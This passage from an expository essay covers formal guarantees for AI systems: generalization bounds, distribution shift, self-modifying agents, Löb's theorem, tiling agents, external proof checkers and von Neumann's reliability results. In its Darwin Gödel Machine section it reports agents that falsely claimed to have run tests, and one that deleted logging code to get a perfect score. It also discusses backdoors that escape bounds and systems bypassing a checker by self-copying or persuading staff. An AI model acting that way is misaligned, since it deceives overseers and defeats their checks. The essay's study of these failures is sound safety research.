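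"Non-vacuous" here means only that the guarantee is better than random guessing. In a typical case that Finzi and colleagues work through, the measured loss is about 2, the guaranteed loss about 3.8 and the loss from guessing about 11. These losses correspond to average probabilities (geometric means) for the right token of about 14 per cent measured, 2 per cent guaranteed and one in 50,000 from guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker example for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with a measured probability of about one in 86 and a guaranteed probability of about one in 12,000, against one in 256,000 for guessing.

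Better compression makes the guarantees tighter. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a student model generates candidate texts for its own training, and a stronger teacher picks which ones to use. The compressed file records only the picks, which are enough to repeat the student's training exactly. Where the two models nearly agree, a pick takes very few bits. The method needs about one bit per weight, which would reduce the largest term in Finzi and colleagues' example from 1.2 to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues report that their guarantees get tighter as models grow, and claim the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights.

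Their guarantee covers the student model but not the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes the same point about earlier work, where a bound for a model rounded to 2 bits per weight may not hold for the original. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) extend the bound to the original model by running it and the compressed model on fresh, unlabelled examples and measuring how often they disagree. If the compressed model is wrong at most 12 per cent of the time and the two disagree on at most 3 per cent of inputs, the original is wrong at most 15 per cent of the time.

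A company with plenty of fresh labelled examples doesn't need a compression bound. Once the network is fixed, the other networks the learner could have chosen no longer matter, so the term ln(1/P(h)) disappears. With 100,000 fresh examples and δ at one in a million, the true error is within 0.8 percentage points of the measured one, however large the network is. Compression bounds are useful mainly when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, and for explaining why large networks work on new data.

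### What a machine-checked bound certifies

A proof assistant can check these theorems. Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart used Rocq to do this in *Certifying the True Error* (2019). Their system, MLCert, proves limits on how far a classifier's error on the whole distribution can exceed its error on a sample. They applied it to simple linear classifiers and small neural networks.

Rocq certifies the inference from the sample to the distribution. The theorem applies only if the sample consists of independent draws from that distribution, and Rocq cannot check how anyone collected the data. The theorem also bounds an average, so it does not show that the classifier is right about any particular input.

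### Assumptions that fail in use

Examples in a dataset are often not independent because some are duplicates. If a dataset of 100,000 invoices contains ten near-identical copies of each of 10,000 distinct invoices, the formula gives a gap about a third of the correct size. Finzi and colleagues avoid assuming that tokens are independent, but their bound covers only the next token after a stretch of text from the training data, whereas a model writing an answer continues its own text. They acknowledge that the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant than its loss on existing text.

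The distribution also changes. Suppose the invoice network is always right about typed invoices and wrong about half of the handwritten ones:

| | Error | Share in training | Share after a new supplier joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0% | 99% | 40% |
| Handwritten | 50% | 1% | 60% |
| Overall error | | 0.5% | 30% |

The 1 per cent error bound still holds for the training distribution, D, but it doesn't apply to the invoices that now arrive. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common, the error can grow by at most a factor of k. Here handwritten invoices became 60 times as common, so k is at least 60. No finite k works if the new inputs include a kind that never occurred in training. Two networks can agree on every invoice that D can produce and disagree on all others, and the training data can't be used to tell them apart. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in D therefore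 adds nothing to the error that the bound limits.

Lamb and colleagues say the certificates for their judges assume that the model being judged, its settings, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the mix of users' prompts all stay the same. If the company upgrades its chatbot, the judge's certificate no longer holds, even if the judge hasn't changed. The examples may include attacks, but attackers can study the judge and look for new prompts that it gets wrong.

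The company can remedy this by collecting labelled examples from the new distribution, but only after the change has happened. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for file length then disappears, provided that nobody used the new examples to choose the model. With 10,000 new examples, the true error is within 2.6 percentage points of the measured error, for the same δ.

A bound also covers only the loss someone chose to measure. Zhu and colleagues guarantee how often the model's code will pass the tests supplied with each programming task, so code that passes poor tests counts as correct. Lamb and colleagues guarantee how often a judge agrees with the dataset's labels, which may themselves be wrong.

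### Exact answers on digital hardware

PAC bounds allow some errors. In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) ask what a digital computer can guarantee if it must always be right and its inputs are real numbers. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, but a program can read only finitely many before it answers.

Boche and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve a classification problem in which two classes come arbitrarily close together, as they usually do for physical quantities. For example, a program might have to report a fever at 38 degrees or above. If the true temperature is exactly 38, the program can take ever more accurate readings, but no reading rules out a value slightly below 38. If it keeps taking readings, it never answers. If it reports a fever after some number of readings, it will also wrongly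 report one for a temperature just under 38 that gives the same readings.

A similar result has been proved about learning. For any learning algorithm and any fixed number of examples, there is a network whose weights the algorithm cannot recover, even approximately, from examples of its outputs. The algorithm also cannot find different weights that compute exactly the same function. This doesn't rule out a learner whose outputs are nearly always right, which is all a PAC bound guarantees.

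Both obstacles disappear if the data and weights are whole numbers within fixed limits, as they effectively are in a real computer. A classifier is then a finite table of inputs and answers. This has limited practical use because the table for small colour images, each with 3,072 values from 0 to 255, would have about 10^7,398 entries. The positive result about learning is also limited, since it guarantees only that some set of examples identifies the network, not that ordinary data will.

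Rounding can give a problem a different answer from the physical one. In the fever example, the answer changes if a true temperature of 37.96 is rounded to 38.0. Boche and colleagues prove that, for problems like this, no algorithm can always tell when rounding has changed the answer.

This is a modelling gap, and engineers deal with it by stating tolerances. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 degrees, they can guarantee that a program gives the right answer for everyone whose temperature is more than 0.1 degrees from 38, and make no guarantee for the rest. The earlier proof about the car in a crosswind allows for sensor error in the same way. Boche and colleagues suggest that digital hardware may be unable to meet legal demands such as transparency in the settings they study, but they call their own standard strict and say that others are more practical. Their theorems are a good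 reason to distrust a claim of exact correctness about a physical quantity, but a regulator can still require a proof with a stated tolerance.

### Systems that keep learning

A proof about one set of weights no longer applies when the weights change. The statistical bounds can also fail, because a system that acts on what it has learned affects the examples it gets later. If the invoice network blocks a supplier, it may never receive the data that would show whether that supplier was honest.

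The simplest response is to verify again after each update. The company trains a copy of the network, runs the verifier on it, and replaces the old weights only if the proof succeeds. How much work this takes depends on how the original proof was organised. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car in the crosswind is safe with any network that has the required property, so after an update the company only has to repeat the proof that the network has that property. For small networks, this can take seconds or minutes. If the verifier runs out of time, the company has to keep the old weights, even if the new ones are safe. A large language model has no such proof to repeat, so the company can only test it again.

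Another approach is to prove a property for a whole set of weights and keep the weights inside that set after every update. For example, a network with one weight might compute y = w · x, where x is between −1 and 1 and y must stay between −2 and 2. Every w from −2 to 2 is safe. One proof covers all future updates if the software resets w to the nearest limit whenever an update would take it outside this range.

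With two layers, y = v · ReLU(w · x), safety requires the product of v and w to stay between −2 and 2. Keeping each of them between −1.41 and 1.41 ensures this, but also rules out safe combinations such as v = 0.5 and w = 3. In a deep network, such simple limits can rule out most of what the network could usefully learn. A limit applied to the network's output, like the earlier block on overpayments, lets the network learn freely.

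Some agents learn without changing their weights, by saving notes and reading them later. A proof about the weights remains valid, but it covers the agent's later behaviour only if the allowed inputs include every note the agent might write.

Adaptive control, a branch of engineering, goes further and proves things about the learning rule itself. Suppose a machine should stay at position 0 and is currently at position x. It moves at a speed of a · x + u, where a is an unknown constant and u is the controller's push. The controller uses u = −k · x and increases k at the rate x². To prove that this works, define:

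```
V = x² + (k − a − 1)²
rate of change of V = 2x · (a·x − k·x) + 2(k − a − 1) · x² = −2x²
```

V never increases, so x and k stay bounded, and a short further argument shows that x approaches 0. The controller does not need to determine the value of a, and the proof covers every value that k takes as it adapts.

The proof depends on the equation for the machine's speed. If a steady wind pushes the machine, x never reaches 0, so k keeps growing. In a real machine with a slight delay, a large k eventually causes violent swings. Engineers can handle such cases, but each method needs its own assumptions about the machine. Nobody has a comparable equation for the people who use a chatbot. The proof also covers only this learning rule, so it would not apply if the system rewrote the rule.

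## Systems that change or replace themselves

An adaptive controller keeps the same learning rule while its numbers change, so one proof can cover everything it learns. A more general AI system might rewrite the rule itself, or write the program that replaces it. Yudkowsky's early argument for formal proof was about systems like this, and it starts from a short calculation. Suppose each change has a chance p of ruining the system's goals, independently of the other changes. The chance that at least one of N changes does so is

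```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

If each change carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, a system that makes a billion changes has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. A 1 per cent chance repeated over 100 changes gives almost the same result. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that the purpose of proof here is to stop each change from adding its own independent chance of catastrophe, not to provide absolute safety.

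### When small risks add up

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every time. More generally, let p_i be the chance that change number i fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that nothing ever goes wrong is then

```
(1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · (1 − p_3) · …
```

As long as each p_i is below 1, this product stays above zero over an unlimited series of changes exactly when the p_i have a finite sum. For example, if the first change has a 1 per cent chance of failing and each later change has half the chance of the one before, the total risk always stays below 2 per cent. A system that got steadily better at checking its own changes might achieve this, but the changes might also get larger and harder to check.

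Proof could reduce the later risks much faster. Suppose a system approves every change by a proof from the same axioms, and those axioms have a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that matters. The chance of failing for this reason is at most one in 1,000, whether the system makes ten changes or a billion, because all the changes share one possible mistake. Each check also brings a new chance of a hardware fault, but checking each proof on several chips makes these faults very unlikely to matter. If three chips check every proof, and each independently accepts a bad one once in a billion times, all three will accept it once in 10^27 times. Over a billion changes, the chance of this happening is about 10^−18.

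The risk is shared only while the assumptions stay the same. A successor that runs on new hardware, works in a new environment or has a new specification needs new assumptions, and each of these adds its own risk of being wrong.

The formula also treats every failure as permanent. If people notice a bad change and restore the previous version, they may lose very little. The argument is therefore strongest for systems capable enough to hide a change in their goals or prevent anyone from reversing it.

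### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that rewrites its own code only when it has a proof that the rewrite would increase its utility. *Gödel Machines* describes a system that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a utility function that scores its performance, and axioms that describe its hardware and initial code. *2006* (2007), a later overview, adds axioms for whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine spends part of its time searching for a proof that justifies a rewrite. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may alter any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

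The machine must prove that switching to the new program now is better than continuing to search, not just that the new program is better than the old one. Suppose the machine earns one point a second, has 1,000 seconds left, and finds a rewrite that would double its earnings. Switching now would give it 2,000 points. But if another 100 seconds of searching would uncover a rewrite that earns three points a second, waiting would give it 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. Because of this requirement, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) calls each rewrite globally optimal, but it is optimal only according to the machine's own axioms and utility function, either of which could be wrong.

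Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because the search takes so much computation. Schmidhuber suggested a version of universal search, a method that runs all possible programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits a share of about 2^(−L) of the time. A 100-bit program gets about one step in every 10^30, so on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, its first step would come after about 40 trillion years. The method is still optimal in theory, because this delay is a constant factor that does not grow with the size of the problem.

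Most useful changes cannot be proved useful, even with a faster search. For example, whether new instructions make a coding agent better at repairing software depends on the software people ask it to repair, and no axioms describe that software well enough for a proof either way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name, keeps the self-rewriting but replaces proof with testing. It starts from a coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system:

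1. picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well;
2. has that agent study a record of its failures and edit its own Python code;
3. tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model's weights never change. The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better agent later.

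After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The successful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files and a step that compares several attempts at the same repair.

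Scores on a limited number of tasks depend partly on luck. The best agents took 200 SWE-bench tasks. If 80 agents had all stayed at a true success rate of 20 per cent and had each taken 200 tasks, the luckiest would typically have scored about 27 per cent. Luck therefore cannot explain a rise to 50 per cent, but it could easily explain a small gain from one version to the next, so the system will sometimes favour a change that has no effect or is slightly harmful.

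Zhang and colleagues also report a more serious failure. Some agents claimed to have run software tests when they had not. The researchers tried to remove this behavior by scoring agents with a program that looked for markers recording each real use of a tool. Despite instructions not to, one agent removed the code that printed the markers. The program could then no longer detect false claims, and the agent got a perfect score. A Gödel machine might have done the same. If its utility function had been this score, it could have proved that removing the markers was beneficial, because doing so raised the score.

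The researchers recorded every change and ran the agents in isolation with time limits, so they could see what an agent had done and discard a bad version. Testing is therefore reasonable for such experiments, but not for a change that nobody could undo.

### Löb's theorem

A system that did rely on proofs would face an obstacle in logic. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". We might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, because this says only that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it cannot:

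```
if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ
```

T can therefore vouch for its own proof of φ only if it already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result T′. Since φ is false in T′, and □φ would make it true, T′ proves that T does not prove φ.
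3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction. T′ can follow this argument too, so T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Consider an agent A0 that acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It is thinking of replacing itself with A1, a more capable program that follows the same rule. Write S(b) for "action b is safe". A0's reasoning would go like this:

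1. To approve A1, A0 must prove that, for every action b, if A1 does b, then S(b).
2. By reading A1's code, A0 can prove that if A1 does b, then □S(b).
3. To get from □S(b) to S(b), A0 needs T to prove □S(b) → S(b) for every b that A1 might do.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for those actions that it already proves safe.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that proving each of A1's possible actions safe in advance would defeat the purpose of building a successor. If A0 could work out what A1 would do in every situation, A1 would not be any smarter than A0. The paper contrasts a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Nobody can list the general's decisions beforehand, so A0 has to reason about A1 in general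 terms, which returns it to the third step.

If T's axioms are true, T never proves that a dangerous action is safe, so A1 never takes one. But A0 cannot prove in T that A1 will avoid dangerous actions, because T cannot rule out that it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that a dangerous action is safe. So although A0 relies on T's proofs every time it acts, it cannot justify handing over to another program that relies on them in the same way.

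An agent also faces this difficulty without creating a new program if its plan for today depends on its own decisions tomorrow, because it has to trust its future self in the same way. A Gödel machine faces it too if it makes one improvement now, keeps its proof searcher to find others later, and has to prove that the later improvements will be good.

### Partial solutions

In "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff look for agents that will approve a successor of the same design, which will approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They describe several partial solutions.

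The simplest approach is a countdown. It starts with a system T_0. T_1 is T_0 plus axioms stating that whatever T_0 proves is true, T_2 is built from T_1 in the same way, and so on up to T_100. An agent that uses T_100 can approve a successor that uses T_99, because it only has to trust a system weaker than its own. The chain ends after 100 replacements. Each agent can also prove slightly less than the one that built it, although the purpose was to build more capable successors.

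A more ingenious version uses a countdown with no known end. Any proof in ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, can be written as a number, and the countdown stops at the first number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. Agent n checks that n is not that number, which is a simple calculation, and then trusts agent n + 1. Mathematicians generally believe that ZFC is consistent, in which case the countdown never stops. The designers would be relying on that belief, but the agents must not adopt it as an axiom. If they did, they could prove that the chain of trust never ends, and an argument like the one behind Löb's theorem would show that their own systems are inconsistent.

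Another method leaves the length of the countdown unspecified. Every agent uses the same system, which contains a symbol κ for some unknown whole number. Its special axiom is, roughly:

```
if κ > 0 and this system proves a statement about κ,
then the same statement is true of κ − 1
```

Suppose each agent has to prove "nothing dangerous happens in the next κ steps". The parent checks its own current step directly. Because its successor will act only on a proof covering κ steps, the parent can use its axiom to conclude that the first κ − 1 of them are safe. Adding the parent's own step gives the κ safe steps it had to prove. The successor can use the same argument, so the pattern can repeat without limit.

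This restricts the goals an agent can have. The proof must work for every value of κ, including 0, where "nothing dangerous happens in the next κ steps" is trivially true. "The disease will be cured within κ steps" is false at 0 unless the disease has already been cured. The method therefore works better for goals of preventing an outcome than for goals of achieving one.

Even with a suitable logic, an agent needs a standard for approving a change. "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" rejects the obvious ones. An agent cannot prove that an action is the best possible one, since it would have to consider every alternative. Accepting anything above a fixed threshold is too weak, because a successor much worse than the present agent may still pass. It also considers Schmidhuber's rule for switching programs underspecified. An agent could instead accept a change if it can prove the change is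 no worse than some default. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that certain agents of this kind can approve similar successors, but only in environments with a specific structure about which the agent can prove some basic facts. Most environments where people would want to use such an agent do not meet these conditions.

All these methods assume that the agent requires certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that act on probabilities instead.

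### An attempt to build one

Pen-and-paper arguments of this kind can hide missing steps. Ramana Kumar, whose verified sorting program and question-answering box were described earlier, and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI therefore tried to build a self-replacing agent inside a proof assistant. The Future of Life Institute's page *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a grant of $36,750 for the project.

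*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes an agent in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can inspect, build, destroy and reprogram one another. A robot can therefore replace its own program through an ordinary action in the simulation. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a particular robot is never destroyed.

The agent is arranged like a large model with a small checker in front of it. A complicated, untrusted suggester proposes a command along with a proof, and a small, trusted verifier accepts the command only if the proof shows that it is no worse than a default. But the command may install a new agent with its own suggester and verifier. The old verifier will approve this only if the proof covers everything the new agent might do, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. Kumar and Fallenstein planned to avoid this obstacle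 with model polymorphism, a technique related to the unspecified countdown. A system at level κ + 1 can trust proofs from level κ, and moving up a level requires assuming that even larger infinite sets exist.

By early 2017, the parts had reached these stages:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| CakeML, the programming language, with a verified compiler | Finished |
| Automatic translation from logic into CakeML, with proofs | Finished |
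| Candle, a proof assistant that is itself verified | In progress |
| Formal definition of Botworld | Finished |
| Design of the suggester and verifier | Finished |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
| Proof that the suggester-verifier agent is correct | Partial |

The agent has to run a suggester that arrives as data, but CakeML had no verified way to run new code in the middle of a program, so Kumar and Fallenstein copied the suggester's code into the agent's. The size of the proofs was also a problem. To prove anything about its future in Botworld, the suggester needs definitions of Botworld, of its utility function and of the machinery for trusting successors, all written inside a copy of the logic that the verifier uses. The time to process these definitions grew faster than their number. Kumar and Fallenstein partly solved this by replacing definitions with axioms where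 they could.

They thought that the agent could be finished, but with more effort than they had expected. Kumar estimated that it would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into CakeML and the other tools. Candle and a verified way to run new code in CakeML have since been completed, but the Botworld agent apparently has not. The estimate dates from before AI models could write long proofs, so the remaining work might now be much quicker. A finished agent would show that the logic works in full detail, but not how to build a useful self-improving system, because Botworld is exactly defined by a few rules and the real world is not.

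### Keeping the checker outside the chain

People can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the checker out of the system's control. They can install a proof checker for T and let the system act only when the checker accepts a proof that the action is safe. They can then replace the model behind the checker every day without any version having to prove anything about the next. The guarantee still depends on T's theorems being true. Löb's theorem prevents T from proving this in general, but people can still have good reasons to believe it, as they do for ordinary arithmetic.

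A system can even approve successors by itself if people change what it has to prove. Instead of proving that A1's actions are safe, A0 could prove this:

```
A1 acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe,
and it builds only successors that follow this same rule
```

A0 can establish this by examining A1's code, as in the second step of the earlier argument. The obstacle was inferring actual safety from that result, and people now make that inference themselves by deciding to trust T. The system could also replace its checker with a faster one, after proving that the new checker accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. That is an ordinary proof that two programs agree, like the one relating Certigrad's simple gradient code to its faster version.

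The drawback is that the system cannot change T on its own authority. If a successor needs a new axiom, such as a corrected description of how a chemical reacts, T usually cannot prove that the axiom is true, so people have to decide whether to accept it. A system that keeps learning about the world would need such decisions often. Each could introduce a new mistake, so the risk that proof was supposed to remove would accumulate again.

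A fixed checker also can't stop actions that bypass it. The system might copy itself to a computer that has no checker, or persuade an employee to switch the checker off. But if every action goes through the checker, the guarantee still holds after any change that leaves the checker in place. Gumbau Mezquita's argument that no certificate can remain valid after self-modification therefore doesn't apply to this limited kind of certificate.

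Löb's theorem is thus a problem for an agent that must decide for itself, using only proofs, whether an equally trusting successor will be safe. Companies that replace one language model with another don't face this problem because they rely on tests and judgement. If they wanted proofs, they would get stuck well before the third step of A0's argument. A0 could read A1's rule in its code, but a language model's decisions come from its weights, and nobody can prove that the weights follow any such rule.

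### What MIRI wanted from proof

The aim of MIRI's published agenda was a formal understanding of which problem an AI system should solve, and of why a particular design would solve it. Soares and Fallenstein call program verification crucial for extremely reliable software, but they leave it out of the agenda because many other researchers already work on it. The agenda was not a plan to build an AI system and prove the whole system safe, although MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem has given some readers that impression.

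Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves. The full search is far too large to carry out, but practical chess programs approximate it, which explains why their shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a similar account of an agent that reasons about a smarter one. They started with formal logic because it is a simple setting, although they expected real agents to reason mostly under uncertainty.

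A member of MIRI's staff later wrote that he usually thought of formal proofs as a way to gain strong technical insight into a system, but said some of his colleagues might see it differently. Kumar and Fallenstein called proofs about AI systems premature while the systems' specifications remained unclear. They chose self-replacement because they thought it was the only area where formal methods could already help.

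## Treating the implementation as a probabilistic formal system

A fixed checker can keep its guarantee through any number of changes, but only while the chip runs the checker correctly and the axioms in T are true. Nobody can be certain of either. One proposal is to put this uncertainty into the mathematics. Engineers would still describe the AI system's implementation as a formal system, but each step would hold with a stated probability. In ordinary logic, X and "if X then Y" together prove Y. The probabilistic version is:

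```
X holds with probability at least 1 − a
"if X then Y" holds with probability at least 1 − b
so Y holds with probability at least 1 − a − b
```

When Y is inferred from X and "X implies Y", Y can be false only if at least one of those two premises is false, so the probability that Y is false is at most the sum of their probabilities of being false. By the same rule, a calculation of 10^15 steps, each wrong with probability at most 10^−21, gives a wrong result with probability at most one in a million.

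Two research agendas from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, contain parts of this idea, but neither works out a design. The section on long-term verification in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) lists the need for a general theory that links a functional specification to physical states of affairs. It also leaves open whether methods other than proof would meet the same obstacle as proof when a system has to trust a similar system. In *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), Richard Mallah suggests that probabilities for logical statements could help an agent decide how confident to be about a more capable successor.

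In his interview with MIRI, Klein distinguished two ways of using probability in verification. Engineers can reason about probabilities inside the proof, or they can write an ordinary proof and then ask how likely the system is to work, considering everything the proof assumes.

A proof has to include probability when the program makes random choices. Klein's example is FireWire, a standard for connecting devices by cable. When two devices have to settle which is in charge, each flips a virtual coin, and they try again if the results match. The chance of 20 matches in a row is 1/2^20, or less than one in a million. Engineers can prove how unlikely a long delay is, even though nobody can predict which device will win. David Cock, one of Klein's doctoral students, used related methods in Isabelle to study how fast a kernel could leak information through hidden channels.

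### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Faulty hardware also makes a machine's steps random. Early computers used vacuum tubes, which failed often. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from such parts.

Errors accumulate if nothing corrects them. Suppose a memory cell rewrites its one bit every cycle and has a 0.5 per cent chance of flipping it by mistake each time. After 500 cycles, the chance that it still holds the right bit is 50.3 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing.

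Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of the machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are:

```
3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³
```

At p = 1 per cent this is 0.0298 per cent, so voting makes errors about 34 times rarer. But the voter is also a component. If it gives the wrong output with probability ε, the total becomes

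```
ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)
```

If ε is also 1 per cent, the result is wrong 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine whose answer comes from a single final component cannot be more reliable than that component.

Voting is still worthwhile in a long calculation because it stops errors from building up. If the machine votes after every step, the error rate settles at about ε + 3ε² when ε is small. When ε is above one in six, voting cannot keep the error rate down, and the output drifts towards random guessing. Von Neumann's proof for general networks needed a much stricter limit on ε of 0.73 per cent. It also roughly tripled the number of components with each extra step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 components.

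He then found a cheaper construction that also avoids dependence on one last component. Each signal travels on a bundle of N wires instead of one. If at least 93 per cent of the wires are on, the signal counts as "yes". If at most 7 per cent are on, it counts as "no", and anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, a further stage of components pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. For components that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a later editor recalculated von Neumann's figures as follows:

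| Wires in each bundle | Chance that one operation malfunctions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10^−19 |

Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To average eight hours between errors, the computer can make only one error in about 1.4 × 10^13 tube operations, which requires bundles of about 14,000 wires. He considered bundles that large impractical with the technology of his time. No bundle is large enough if the components fail more than about 1.07 per cent of the time.

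### When the copies fail together

All these figures assume that the components fail independently. Suppose each of three copies is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a shared cause, such as a dip in the power supply, which makes all three wrong at once. The majority is then wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as before. Adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1 per cent, because the shared cause affects them all.

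Von Neumann saw that a machine could create such links between errors by itself. In a circuit that feeds its output back into its input, a component may receive the result of its own earlier error. His example is a circuit that should switch on at every second tick. If it misses once, it stays out of step until it makes another error. His bundles therefore need a stage that shuffles the wires, so that wires carrying copies of the same error do not feed into the same vote. He found it plausible that most complicated shuffles would work, but did not give a rigorous construction.

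The earlier estimate that three chips would all accept the same bad proof once in 10^27 times also depends on the chips failing independently. Chips of the same model share a design, so they can share a fault. If there is a one in a million chance that a design fault makes all three accept that proof, the true figure is about one in a million. Using chips from different companies helps, provided that they do not all run the same faulty checker.

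Voting is least useful for software and trained networks, because copies of a program contain the same bugs and copies of a network make the same mistake on the same input. Even networks trained separately are likely to share some mistakes if they learned from the same examples.

### Checking a probabilistic model of an agent

An agent built on a language model behaves randomly by design, because the software samples each token from a probability distribution. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's implementation as a finite control program with memory and a random component, such as a language model, that makes choices. If the memory has a fixed size, the agent has a finite number of states, and a tool can calculate the probability that the agent reaches a bad one.

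Take the agent that pays invoices, and suppose it keeps a note of each supplier's bank details. A very simple model has three states, and the table gives the chance of moving from one to another with each invoice:

| Current state | Notes correct | Notes wrong | Thief paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes correct | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Notes wrong | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Thief paid | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is a Markov model, which means that the next state depends only on the current one. The company might require that the chance of paying a thief within 1,000 invoices be at most 5 per cent. In PRISM, a probabilistic model checker that Klein mentions, from Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford, the requirement looks like this:

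```
P<=0.05 [ F<=1000 "thief_paid" ]
```

Here F means "at some point". Write c_k for the chance of paying a thief within k invoices when the notes are correct, and w_k for the same chance when they are wrong. Both start at zero, and the table gives:

```
c_(k+1) = 0.99 · c_k + 0.01 · w_k
w_(k+1) = 0.90 · c_k + 0.09 · w_k + 0.01
```

After two invoices, c is 0.0001. After 1,000, it is about 0.103, which is about twice what the requirement allows. The company can also use the model to compare remedies. If a second check on bank details cuts the 0.01 in the second row to 0.001, and the notes stay wrong in the remaining cases, c after 1,000 invoices falls to about 0.011.

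The calculation is exact only for the model. A real agent's next action can depend on everything in its context, but the model's three states record only whether the notes are right. Thieves may also send several forgeries in a row, so one forged invoice can make the next more likely. Adding states would capture some of this, but someone would have to estimate more probabilities.

### What a proof is worth when its assumptions are uncertain

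Klein's other use of probability leaves the proof alone. Let F be the event that the system fails, and A the event that all the proof's assumptions are true. Every failure happens either with A true or with A false, so

```
P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A)
     ≤ P(F given A) + P(not A)
```

If someone has proved that the system cannot fail under its assumptions, the first term is zero. The second term is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false. Unlike the voting formula, this bound holds regardless of how the assumptions depend on one another.

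Consider a stack of five layers, with guesses that are purely for illustration:

| Assumption | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The world model covers everything that matters | 10% |
| The specification matches what people want | 1% |
| The chips compute correctly | 0.1% |
| The compiler translates the program correctly | 0.01% |
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | 0.0001% |

The total is 11.11 per cent. Proving the compiler correct might take years and would reduce this only to 11.10 per cent, whereas halving the doubt about the world model would reduce it to 6.11 per cent. The weakest assumption accounts for almost all of the total, so proving more about the stronger layers barely changes it.

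The actual risk may be much lower than the bound, because a false assumption often does no harm, as when a compiler mistranslates an instruction that the program never uses. The entries must also refer to the same period, because the chance that a chip fails grows with every operation, while the chance that the specification contains a mistake stays the same however long the system runs.

Klein described a similar argument by the computer scientist John Rushby, who separates the probability that a system is perfect from the uncertainty that remains about the world. Even a perfect system can fail because a part wears out or someone destroys it. Verification makes perfection more likely but doesn't prevent such failures. Klein concluded that it may make little sense to verify a system whose best possible version would be right only half the time, and that verification is most useful where engineers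 can describe the requirements and the system precisely. They can do this much better for a matrix multiplier than for an agent that deals with the public.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

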